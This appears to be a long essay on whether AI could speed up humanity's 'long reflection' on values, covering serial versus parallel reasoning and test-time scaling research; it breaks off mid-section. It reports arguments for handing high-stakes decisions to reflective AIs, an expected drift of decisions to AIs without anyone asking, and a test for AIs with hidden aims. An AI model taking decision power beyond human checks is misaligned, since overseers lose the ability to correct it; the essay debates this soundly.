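# Compressing Civilizational Moral Reflection with AI

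## The long reflection and the reasons to shorten it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe from extinction, would work out what is worth doing with the future and hold off on irreversible steps until it had a good enough answer. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, popularized the idea between 2018 and 2020, mentioning lengths from centuries to a million years. More recently, some writers have suggested that advanced AI could do the same thinking in years, or even weeks. Whether that could work depends a good deal on the purpose of the reflection.

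### Safety, then thought, then action

Ord made the long reflection part of a larger strategy in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting extinction and anything else that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. His strategy has three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", which Ord describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential, which for Ord could mean a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts trillions of years.

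Safety comes first because risk accumulates over time. A civilisation that runs a one-in-six risk every century has about one chance in 80 million of lasting 10,000 years. Even a constant risk of one in 10,000 per year leaves it only a 37% chance of lasting that long. So nobody can plan to think for millennia until the risk is very small, and it has to stay that way.

The middle phase exists to prevent lock-in, a state in which values or institutions can no longer change. A country that can amend its constitution by a two-thirds vote can correct a bad clause, if slowly. If the constitution had no amending procedure and were policed by machines built to enforce it forever, the bad clause would be locked in. In an interview that MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) reproduces at length, MacAskill wanted as little locked in as possible before the reflection ended. He thought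 humanity shouldn't even commit to one way of doing moral philosophy. The changes he was happy to make beforehand were ones that look good on nearly any moral view, like more intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more time.

### What the reflection is for

The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's stated aim, which has two fallbacks. Ord hopes to find the true answer to the question of which future is best. If moral questions have no true answers, the aim becomes the answer that people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they wouldn't converge, the aim is the best compromise between the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers deals in which the holders of different worldviews divide up the galaxies.

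The first of these aims presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Antirealists deny this. A realist holds that slavery in ancient Athens would have been wrong even if every Athenian, including the slaves, had approved of it. An antirealist may condemn it just as strongly, but thinks the condemnation rests only on attitudes, perhaps ours or those the Athenians would have reached had they thought harder. MacAskill said in 2018 that he was sympathetic to realism, and he treated the long reflection partly as a test of it. He hoped that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there was any fact of the matter.

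An antirealist can still want the reflection to happen. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality with beauty: someone who thinks beauty is subjective can agree that the way to make the universe more beautiful is to think carefully about how. That seems right, but the antirealist then has to explain which careful thinking counts, since on their view there is no independent truth to check it against.

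The usual account appeals to idealised deliberation, which is reflection with more facts, more time and fewer errors of reasoning. A man who eats cheap chicken might ask what he would think of it if he had seen inside the farm, had a free month to think, and had a friend to point out his mistakes in logic. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts on antirealism, describes a much more elaborate version in a comment on Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024). He imagines a comfortable mansion by a lake and a superintelligent adviser who knows the various schools of philosophy. The adviser can also run experiments on simulated copies of the person reflecting, such as having one copy read the same moral philosophers in a different order to see whether it ends up with different values. Gloor doubts that anyone could make such a setup neutral. Somebody has to choose the company,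 the order of the arguments and whether the person alters their own mind along the way, and each choice may influence the result.

Many moral philosophers would say that the person in the mansion spends her days looking for reflective equilibrium, by adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit. Say she starts with the principle that one should always save the greatest number of lives. She then considers a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, and she judges that the surgeon must not do it. Because this judgement conflicts with her principle, she can either restrict the principle, perhaps by adding that nobody may use a person merely as a supply of parts, or keep it and accept the killing. She takes the result to the next case, where it may cause another conflict. Each step needs the outcome of the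 step before, which affects how much faster the process can go.

### Ten thousand years as a price

EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, an entry in the reference work of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good), collects estimates of how long the reflection would last. Ord's estimate is "centuries (or more)". A research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, gives thousands or millions of years. MacAskill has given several estimates. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that interviewed him in January 2018, summarised his view as hundreds or thousands of years, though in the interview he pictured 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In September of that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to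 AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he said perhaps a million years. Later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* episode, he said tens of thousands.

These figures span four orders of magnitude, which matters less than it would in a forecast because they are mostly judgments about how much time reflection would be worth. Ord writes that it would be "worth spending" centuries before committing to one vision of the future, and he says openly that he is guessing. MacAskill reasoned by proportion. He said that a person choosing a career ought to give the choice at least a few minutes, and that for a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it the equivalent is tens of thousands of years. His arithmetic is roughly right. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as 48 minutes out of a working life of about 80,000 hours, and a million years out of a billion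 is the same share as two working weeks.

Both men, then, argued that it would be acceptable for humanity to spend 10,000 years on moral philosophy if it had to, but neither gave a reason to think it would take that long. Their argument therefore allows for a shorter process. But their figures don't help us judge whether a given shorter process is long enough, and they don't separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting for new experience or for other people to be persuaded.

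### From millennia to weeks

In 2024, Aldred described in a footnote to his list how views on the length of the reflection had changed. He wrote that people originally discussed it lasting 10,000 years or more, but had more recently taken seriously the possibility that it could last just weeks. They also thought wall-clock time was probably a poor measure of its length, because very many superfast AIs would likely do most of the thinking.

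Wall-clock time is the time that passes for people outside the process. Subjective time is the thinking time that passes for whoever is doing the reasoning. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and 10,000 subjective years in ten calendar years. To finish those 10,000 years in four weeks, it would have to run about 130,000 times faster than a human brain, unless it could share the work among many minds.

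Although Aldred was reporting private conversations, his footnote is decent evidence that opinion had shifted among people working on the subject. But he gives no argument for the figure of weeks, so the footnote is no evidence that weeks would be enough.

Stocker had already suggested in 2020, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, that computers might shorten the reflection. He considered this the best reply to his own doubts about whether so long a pause could hold. He took his estimates from the simulation argument (the argument that we may be living inside a computer simulation): all the humans who have ever lived have together performed about 10^36 mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. If finding the answers only takes computing power, a big enough machine might find them in days. This did not reassure Stocker much, because someone would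 still have to build the machine, and the world could go badly wrong in the meantime. He also noted that the reply treats moral philosophy as mostly a matter of computation, a view he found believable for pure mathematics but much less clear for philosophy.

The fast version is now called deep reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* expects AI-assisted thinking to achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It also reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

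The older version also involved AI, but in a different role. MacAskill said in 2018 that it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AIs to figure out what is right and then do it, even though he leaned towards thinking there was a right answer to find. He preferred that AIs do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps devise new moral experiences for them, while humans kept the judgement about right and wrong or handed it over gradually, maybe very slowly. It is hard to see how this arrangement could be compressed into weeks. A diligent reader can finish a few dozen books at most in four weeks, so people would have to either stop judging most of what the AIs produce or slow the process to a pace they can follow.

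### Old errors and new decisions

MacAskill argued against skipping the reflection and acting on what we already believe by pointing to people who were sure of themselves and wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, add Immanuel Kant, an early champion of international cooperation who also thought that women have no place in civil society and that illegitimate children should have fewer legal protections. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the same concern to space settlement. If people had set out for the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Ord (2020), in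 *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, observes that concern for the animals in the modern meat industry came only very recently.

This is a strong argument against doing anything irreversible based on present opinion, but a weaker one for trusting reflection, since Aristotle and Kant had reflected more than almost anybody. Stocker argues that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the thinkers of a long reflection may defend whatever theirs depends on, and he suggests the mass creation and destruction of conscious AIs as a candidate. Dwarkesh Patel raised a related worry on the Dwarkesh Podcast after MacAskill called feminism, democracy and the abolition of slavery huge gains that humanity could have missed. Patel asked whether, if those gains were luck, a thousand years of further reflection might throw them away. MacAskill replied that moral progress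 is not in general a random walk. That is an empirical claim about history, and the case for reflecting at any speed depends quite heavily on it.

The other pressure is that some moral questions may need answers before the reflection begins. Ord wrote that reaching safety is the task of our time and that "the rest can wait" until then. A review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that some of it can't, because which risks to reduce first already depends on unsettled questions in ethics. Reaching safety may also require steps that the reflection was meant to consider beforehand. Stocker argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might take something like a world government, and the economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, thinks a pause of centuries would itself require one.

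Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the century at one in ten, well over half of his estimate of the total risk. Avoiding that catastrophe may require deciding early, and in a way that is hard to revise, what goals very powerful systems should have and who should control them. A reflection held afterwards would come too late to inform those choices. Doing the thinking quickly therefore appeals to anyone who fears repeating Aristotle's mistake and doesn't expect to have centuries in which to avoid it. Aldred accordingly devotes much of his list to institutions. He wants case studies of how the US Constitution, the United Nations and the major arms and climate treaties came about, and especially how long each took, to work out how soon the founders of a long reflection would have to start.

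## The argument that AI could do centuries of moral thinking in years

The case for fast moral reflection rests on five premises:

1. Moral thinking can go much faster than it has gone so far.
2. Thinking fast leads to as good a conclusion as thinking slowly.
3. Nothing essential goes missing if the process skips lived experience and the succession of generations.
4. Someone can tell whether the results are sound.
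5. People may rightly act on results they did not reach.

If all five are true, humanity could finish in a few years the moral thinking for which Ord and MacAskill would have set aside centuries or more, and then act on it.

Population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, illustrates each premise. On totalism, one leading view, a population's value is its total welfare. Critical-level views count only the welfare above some threshold and subtract something for each person below it. If a billion digital minds had lives worth one unit each and the threshold were two, a totalist would count a gain of a billion units and a critical-level theorist a loss of a billion. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, uses this disagreement in *For A Deep Reflection* to show how badly a civilisation could go wrong if it settled space with the wrong moral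 theory.

Suppose a group of AIs works on the question over a weekend and reports that the critical-level view is correct. Before people cancel the billion minds because of that report, they need to believe that the AIs did roughly a century's worth of philosophy that weekend, and that a real century would not have produced a better answer. It must also not matter that nobody involved has lived such a life or grown up among people who do. Somebody has to be able to tell good philosophy from a persuasive mistake, and people who could never have worked out the answer themselves must be entitled to act on it. Someone could accept that the AIs did a century's worth of philosophy and still doubt all the other claims.

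In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that anyone who denies that more reflection would improve our decisions should probably want less of it, because we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already. This is a decent reason to reflect somewhat more than we do now, but it doesn't show whether a weekend of AI reflection would be as good as a century of human reflection.

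### Where the speed would come from

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. They wrote the paper at Forethought, a research centre that studies the transition to advanced AI. They base their argument on growth rates. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

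This growth hardly matters while AIs do little of the work. If humans supply 100 units of research every year, and AIs supply one unit in the first year and ten times as much each year after, the total goes from 101 to 110, then 200, then 1,100. The AI contribution grows at the same rate throughout, but it only becomes large enough to raise the total substantially towards the end.

Faster thinking would probably speed up some kinds of moral progress much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse define technological progress broadly enough to include any intellectual advance, and their list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, the atomic bomb, population ethics, new theories of justice, second-wave feminism and decolonisation. A very fast philosopher could write a new theory of justice in an afternoon, but decolonisation took wars, elections and millions of people changing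 their minds about what they would tolerate. More philosophy probably wouldn't have made it happen ten times sooner.

The two authors expect human brains and institutional timetables to keep limiting how quickly good decisions can be made. For example, the US drug regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting, even in a pandemic. They compare the coming decade to a version of the last century in which technology advanced just as it did, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Talking to 80,000 Hours about the paper, MacAskill imagined a medieval king who has to upgrade from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while still taking in the news that his god doesn't exist. The paper therefore gives reason both to expect an enormous amount of thinking from AIs and to doubt that people could absorb it.

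### Philosophy as an armchair subject

Even if AIs did the research, some fields would advance faster than others. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that we might get through the accelerated decade and still not know what a good diet is, because an ideal trial would have to follow people for 70 years. Particle physicists would have to wait for someone to build a collider. Progress should be fastest in fields where researchers learn by reasoning, running simulations or studying existing data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives mathematics, computer science and computational biology as examples, and moral philosophy seems to fit at least as well. A philosopher trying to find out whether a billion barely happy lives would make the world better needs arguments, test cases and objections, and AIs could produce all of these without waiting for anything outside the computer.

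This argument is the strongest general reason to expect moral thinking to speed up, and it persuades some people who dislike its conclusion. Wei Dai, who has criticized handing philosophy to AI, wrote that AI could plausibly accelerate philosophy and strategic thinking much more than science and technology, because scientists may have to wait for experimental results and philosophers seemingly wouldn't. He added that he wasn't sure what followed from this.

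There is also a little direct experience of AI helping with moral philosophy. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill credits ChatGPT with an enormous boost to his work in formal philosophy. He was developing a theory on which variety has value in itself, so that extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less, and the AI helped him formalise parts of it that were beyond his mathematical training. The help he describes was with the mathematics, though, and no proof will settle whether variety has value in itself.

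Mathematics doesn't need experiments either, but it has proofs, which a colleague or a computer can check line by line. Moral philosophy mostly has neither. It can move quickly because it doesn't have to wait for experimental results, but this also means that observation rarely exposes its mistakes. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step of reasoning may be wrong, so a catastrophic mistake becomes more likely as people take more steps without checking them against the world. If every step were 99% reliable and nothing caught the errors, a chain of 100 steps would be free of error about 37% of the time. Philosophers catch errors by testing their conclusions against judgements about particular cases, so the true figure ought to be higher. It is hard to say how much higher when the cases are as remote from ordinary life as a galaxy of digital minds.

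The armchair argument also covers only the moral progress that comes from philosophical reflection. Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, describes humans as bad at philosophy and easily misled by plausible arguments, yet thinks they have somehow made progress over a very long period. He would like to preserve the conditions in which that happens. Ord replied that he sees the long reflection in much the same way, as continuing a messy process that has involved politics, civil society and religion as well as philosophy. If Ord is right about the history, AIs could speed up the philosophical part a thousandfold while the rest continued at roughly the same pace.

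### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea that a machine might work out where human reflection would lead is older than the idea of the long reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed it as the goal for a very powerful AI. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would then act where the predicted wishes agree.

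The clause about knowing more covers the case of the diamond. The clause about thinking faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking smarter, covers someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a much simpler way if he had another week to think. The clause about the people we wished we were covers Fred's decision to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the AI wouldn't treat the murder as something Fred wants. Finally, people become who they are in the company of others, so Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to predict how each person would turn out alone in a padded cell.

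Yudkowsky was cautious about how far to trust the predictions. They might be very uncertain, contradict one another, or be so far from a person's present outlook that nobody could explain them to her. He called this last problem "distance". As distance grows, a prediction should count for less, and it should weaken sooner as a reason to do something than as a reason to forbid it. Suppose our far-future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons no one alive can follow. Yudkowsky considered this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

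That caution is hard to reconcile with what people now want from fast reflection. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog argues for superintelligent help in finding the best uses of the cosmos, partly because he expects many of them to be weird and counterintuitive. A thousand years of thought done in a few years would probably reach conclusions far from where it started. Under Yudkowsky's rule, those conclusions could be used to veto a plan for the galaxies but could do little to supply one. A veto may still be most of what humanity needs if the main fear is of irreversible mistakes.

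### Who thinks and who decides

Current proposals differ in who does the thinking and who makes the decision, so some rely less on the five premises than others.

| Form | Thinking can go faster | Fast is as good as slow | Experience and generations are dispensable | Someone can check the results | People may act on others' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisers who report to people | For the AIs' share only | Yes | Partly | Yes, one argument at a time | Only where people take advice on trust |
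| Handover to AIs that revise their values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the handover | Yes |
| A reflection process for each individual | Yes | Yes | Less, if the process includes simulated experience | Yes, including whether the model is faithful | Less, if the result counts as one's own |
| Sped-up human minds | Yes | Yes | Generations more than experience | Yes | Yes, for everyone else |

MacAskill favours using AIs as advisers, at least at first. As Wiblin summarises his view, AIs could help people reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others, without promoting a particular morality. A woman who wonders whether to eat meat might get the best arguments on both sides, a description of the farm, and a question about how her view of pigs fits with her view of dogs. She can judge each argument herself, so if she changes her mind, she has reached the conclusion on her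 own. But she still has to read it all at a human pace, which made MacAskill's earlier version hard to compress into weeks.

MacAskill expects that, as many people come to rely on AIs, they will take more of the AIs' advice on trust and, over a period of years, hand them more and more decisions. At some point the AIs will be making the decisions instead of advising on them, perhaps without anyone having asked whether they were ready to.

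A separate process for each person would spare people from reading the arguments themselves. An AI would build a detailed model of one person's mind, run the model through many courses of argument and simulated experience, and tell her what it concluded. Gloor's mansion, with its simulated copies, is close to this. Nobody would have to accept a stranger's morality, although people whose processes reached different conclusions would still have to bargain over anything they share.

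Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, doubts that such a process would save much time. If the AI told her that with more reflection she would come to want as much as possible of a particular crystalline structure, hearing this wouldn't make her want it now. Torges distinguishes learning, which AI can speed up, from "becoming", a change in what a person values, which he thinks she has to go through herself, on the timescale of a human life. She could hand the decision to an AI, but she would first have to choose between one that serves her present values and one that serves the predicted ones, and the forecast alone can't settle that choice. This seems right when the predicted change is large, but when it is small, as with Fred and the wrong box, hearing about the mistake is usually enough.

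Sped-up human minds would be emulations, working computer copies of particular brains that run faster than the originals. An emulated philosopher would start with memories of a human life and could keep having experiences in a simulated world, so supporters of this form don't have to claim that experience is unnecessary. They would still have to explain how a small group of long-lived copies could do without children who grow up to disagree with them. The idea that the reflection might use better minds than ours isn't new. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda, which MichaelA quotes, allowed for a long reflection "with the aid of improved cognitive ability".

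### Handing over to reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the boldest version of this argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He thinks AIs whose values change in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs could be more virtuous than evolved creatures because people would build them with moral aims in mind. They could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to handle hard decisions in rapid succession.

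He prefers this to keeping humans in charge with AI advisers. He says human vetoes wouldn't improve the decisions of wiser AIs, just as an amateur's veto wouldn't improve Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. A critic would dispute the assumption that the AIs are wiser. We know that Carlsen is better at chess because he wins, but population ethics has no comparable test. His other argument is harder to answer. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, so most people would probably ignore AIs that advised drastic action for the sake of wild animals. The moral errors that remain tend to be the ones people least want to correct. But people who would ignore such advice also seem unlikely to give power to AIs that they expect to act on it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already accept something similar when we leave the world to future generations, whose values we know will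 differ from ours.

The AIs' goal would depend on whether moral realism is true. If it is, they should pursue whatever is objectively best. If it isn't, he wants them to act like a parliament representing the views that humans would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up as totalists and a fifth as critical-level theorists, those views would get half and a fifth of the seats. To fill the seats, the AIs would have to predict where human reflection leads, which is nearly the same task that Yudkowsky set in 2004. So the handover would still require choosing the right kind of idealised deliberation.

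AIs might gain power over society's decisions in several ways. Voters might elect an AI, a possibility listed as "President Claude" in Forethought's summary of a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog. Governments might give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Rival groups might also agree to let AIs decide, each believing that its own moral view would win the argument. To make it harder for one company or state to seize control, governments could require that the leading companies' AIs all agree on a plan before anyone carries it out.

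Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for AIs to meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- They are aligned. Strong evidence shows that they have no hidden aims, either because they behaved well when they had a real chance to misbehave or because researchers have inspected their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy, which means that they care about finding the moral truth, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when the evidence changes. Professional philosophers could help to judge this.
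- They have no wish to lock in whatever they happen to value now.
- They are coherent, with stable preferences that change only for good reasons. He thinks that current AIs fail this condition.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. A slight advantage over humans may do for some important decisions, but only immense superiority would justify handing over most of them.
- They have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. After that should come a period in which humans make the high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.

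Most of these conditions concern whether anyone can trust the results. None of them tests whether fast reflection would reach the same conclusions as slow reflection, or whether a mind that has never lived a human life is missing something. Running a company is also an odd test of readiness for moral philosophy. An AI that runs a business badly will lose money, probably within a year or two, while an AI with the wrong view about barely happy lives might fill a galaxy with them and never get a sign of its mistake. Bentham's Bulldog says we could learn whether the AIs' considered view is true or merely theirs by asking them, once we are confident that they are good at philosophy. His answer depends almost entirely on how people gain that confidence. Moorhouse, who hosted the podcast, was sceptical that AIs could evaluate their own philosophical progress as well as the proposal requires.

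As a safeguard if the handover happens early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. This would make a mistake much less harmful, provided people could still recognise it after years of leaving moral thinking to AI.

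## Longer chains of thought or more reasoners at once

AI could make moral thinking faster if each AI thought faster than a person does, or if vastly more of them thought at once. As James Tillman points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, November 2026), companies can add agents by adding hardware much more easily than they can make one agent think faster.

Extra reasoners help only with work that can be divided among them. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel breadth is the number of reasoners working at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Several people can fill in an easy puzzle together because many of the blanks don't depend on one another. In a hard puzzle, many blanks can't be filled in until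 others have been, so most of the people would have to wait.

### Why moral argument has depth

Moral argument often resembles the hard puzzle, in that each step depends on the one before. Totalism implies that enough barely happy lives would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, and critical-level views avoid this with their welfare threshold. But if the threshold is two, adding a thousand people whose lives are worth one unit each counts as a loss of 1,000, while adding ten people in misery, at minus ten each, counts as a loss of only 120, so the theory ranks adding the miserable people as better. Nobody could have made this objection before the threshold was proposed, and there was little reason to propose one until someone had found fault with totalism. A defender now has to amend the theory or accept the result, and the next objection depends on which she does.

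Many reasoners can work in parallel within each step. A thousand reasoners could test the amended theory on a thousand cases at once. They could also prepare replies to objections that nobody has raised yet, but the number of reasoners needed grows very quickly as they look more moves ahead. If there are ten plausible moves at every step, a million reasoners can cover every line of argument to a depth of six moves. Covering twenty moves would take 10^20 reasoners.

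Computer scientists can often make a computation shallower, but only by making it exponentially wider. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with reasonable width (at most some power of the input's size) and very little depth (at most some power of the logarithm of that size). For an input of a million items, the depth might be 20 or 400 steps instead of a million. They call all other problems "inherently serial". Most experts believe that some otherwise tractable problems are inherently serial, though nobody has proved it.

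Moral philosophy is too loosely defined for anyone to prove that it belongs among the problems that need a long chain of steps. Two limits of the theory should also encourage people who want fast reflection. The theory concerns worst cases, so most cases in practice may be easier. And a parallel method may find an approximate answer to a problem whose exact answer needs a long chain of steps. An approximate answer might be enough if humanity mainly needs to avoid terrible uses of the galaxies.

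### A thousand years of labour in 83 days

Many AIs working at once could match the total labour of a long inquiry without matching the depth of its chains of thought. Suppose, for illustration, that ten thousand philosophers each work 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years, for a total of 2 × 10^10 hours. A million AIs that think without a break at ten times human speed do ten million hours of thought every hour, so they would match that total in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

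By then, no single AI has done more than 20,000 hours of thinking, about ten working years. Passing results between AIs wouldn't make the chain longer, since only 20,000 hours of AI thinking time pass from start to finish. The philosophers, handing their work down through the generations, could have built a chain of 2 million hours. So the AIs have done the same amount of work with a hundredth of the possible depth. To match that depth, they would have to run for about 23 years.

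Human philosophy has probably done far less serial thinking than the available time allowed. A philosopher may publish a reply two years after an objection appeared but spend only two months working on it, with the rest of the time going to teaching, other projects and waiting for referees. AIs could avoid those delays even if they thought no faster than the philosopher. A thousand years of philosophy might therefore contain quite little serial thinking, but nobody has measured how much.

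### What limits the total time

A simple formula separates the different sources of delay:

T = W + S/k + P/(kN)

T is the wall-clock time of the whole process. W is world-paced work, which has to wait for events, experience or people outside the process. S is serial thinking, and P is thinking that can be divided among reasoners. W, S and P are measured in the years that one reasoner at human speed would need. k is the speed-up, and N is the number of reasoners.

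Say a project would take one such reasoner 1,000 years, with W = 20, S = 180 and P = 800. These numbers are made up, but changing them shows what matters most.

| Change | W | S | P | k | N | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many fast reasoners | 20 | 180 | 800 | 100 | 10,000 | 21.8 |
| Many reasoners at human speed | 20 | 180 | 800 | 1 | 10,000 | 200.1 |
| One fast reasoner | 20 | 180 | 800 | 100 | 1 | 29.8 |
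| Many reasoners, ten times faster again | 20 | 180 | 800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20.2 |
| More world-paced work | 200 | 180 | 620 | 100 | 10,000 | 201.8 |

In the first case, a thousand years of reflection shrink to about 22, and 20 of those are spent on work that can only move at the world's pace. A single fast reasoner would finish long before ten thousand slow ones. Once the reasoners are both fast and numerous, making them even faster would save less than two years.

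This is an extension of Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If a fraction f of a job can't be divided, then N processors speed it up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/N), which never exceeds 1/f. Here 200 of the 1,000 years can't be divided, so extra reasoners alone can make the project at most five times faster. Faster thinking also shortens S, but not W, so the total speed-up is at most 1,000/20, or fifty times.

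To finish in four weeks with S at 180 years, the reasoners would have to think about 2,300 times faster than people, and all the world-paced work would have to fit into the same four weeks. Buying better computers would help less with the second requirement.

### Experiments on longer and wider thinking

Researchers have directly compared depth and breadth in language models using test-time scaling, which gives a model more computation while it answers a question. The extra computation can go toward one long chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before answering, or toward many separate attempts followed by a vote. Researchers usually measure the computation in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

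Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on graduate-level science questions and two years of a hard American school mathematics competition. They compared voting among three, six or nine independent attempts by the same model with having the model use the same number of tokens on successive attempts, each building on the last. The successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was 76.7% to 30.0%.

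That gap probably exaggerates the value of working in sequence, because each independent attempt had to stop at 4,096 tokens, and a hard competition problem may need more. The gap was also much smaller in the science results, where four of the five models gained three percentage points or less from working in sequence with six attempts.

Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain using the same compute, though it could still raise scores by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long tasks carried out step by step, voting helped only slightly, far less than a chain of thought did. It also notes that voting has been highly competitive in other work on mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the advantage of longer chains depends on the task. *Let Me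 Think!* (2025) uses graph problems to give theoretical reasons why one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones.

Repeated attempts work poorly when the right answer is rare. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about 700 tries for an even chance of solving it at least once, and a single correct answer would then lose a vote to hundreds of wrong ones. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems this way, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

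Longer chains also help only up to a point. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), a model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that beyond roughly 7,000 tokens, extra thinking changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Both studies made the model continue by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning when it was about to stop. This may have led it to revise correct answers, as a person might if told to keep thinking about a sum they had finished.

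Better training seems to raise this limit. Tillman describes an experiment in which a model wrote 8,000 tokens, lost all but the last 4,000, and carried on. In training it had at most about 24,000 tokens per problem, yet its scores on competition mathematics were still rising at 128,000. A model with ordinary training stopped improving at about its training limit. He thinks leading AI companies began to achieve something similar around the end of 2025, at least in some fields, but calls the evidence circumstantial because the companies don't publish the relevant details.

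Even then, an hour of machine thought may not be worth an hour of human thought. Tillman cites an analysis by Toby Ord that uses data from the UK's AI Security Institute to compare how much AI systems and people gain from working longer on a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to improve as much as a person does by working ten times longer. Its successor, Opus 4.6, needed 46 times as many. The error bars are large and the newer model did much better, but if something similar holds for moral philosophy, an AI that writes a hundred times faster than a person has an effective k well below 100 on long problems.

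### From mathematics to ethics

Depth matters in these experiments because later steps use earlier ones, which is also true of moral argument. It is much less clear that the gains in accuracy would carry over. A competition problem has a known answer, so researchers can tell when extra thinking helps, and developers can reward helpful thinking during training. Tillman expects long thinking to help most in fields like mathematics and hacking, where partial progress is easy to recognise. After decades of argument, philosophers still disagree about whether critical-level views were progress over totalism, so it is hard to see how a developer would reward a model for partial progress towards the right population ethics.

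Longer reasoning doesn't always help, even on questions with right answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that it stopped helping, and sometimes hurt, on questions that mainly test factual knowledge. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't work it out by thinking for longer. Some moral questions are similar because they depend on facts about what a life is like. Others, such as the conflict between theories of population ethics, are closer to mathematics. I expect longer reasoning to help most with finding contradictions and least with deciding which of two conflicting judgements to give up.

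### When the reasoners share their mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a reasonable basis for hoping that many reasoners could make up for shallow thinking. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. As an odd-numbered group of such voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

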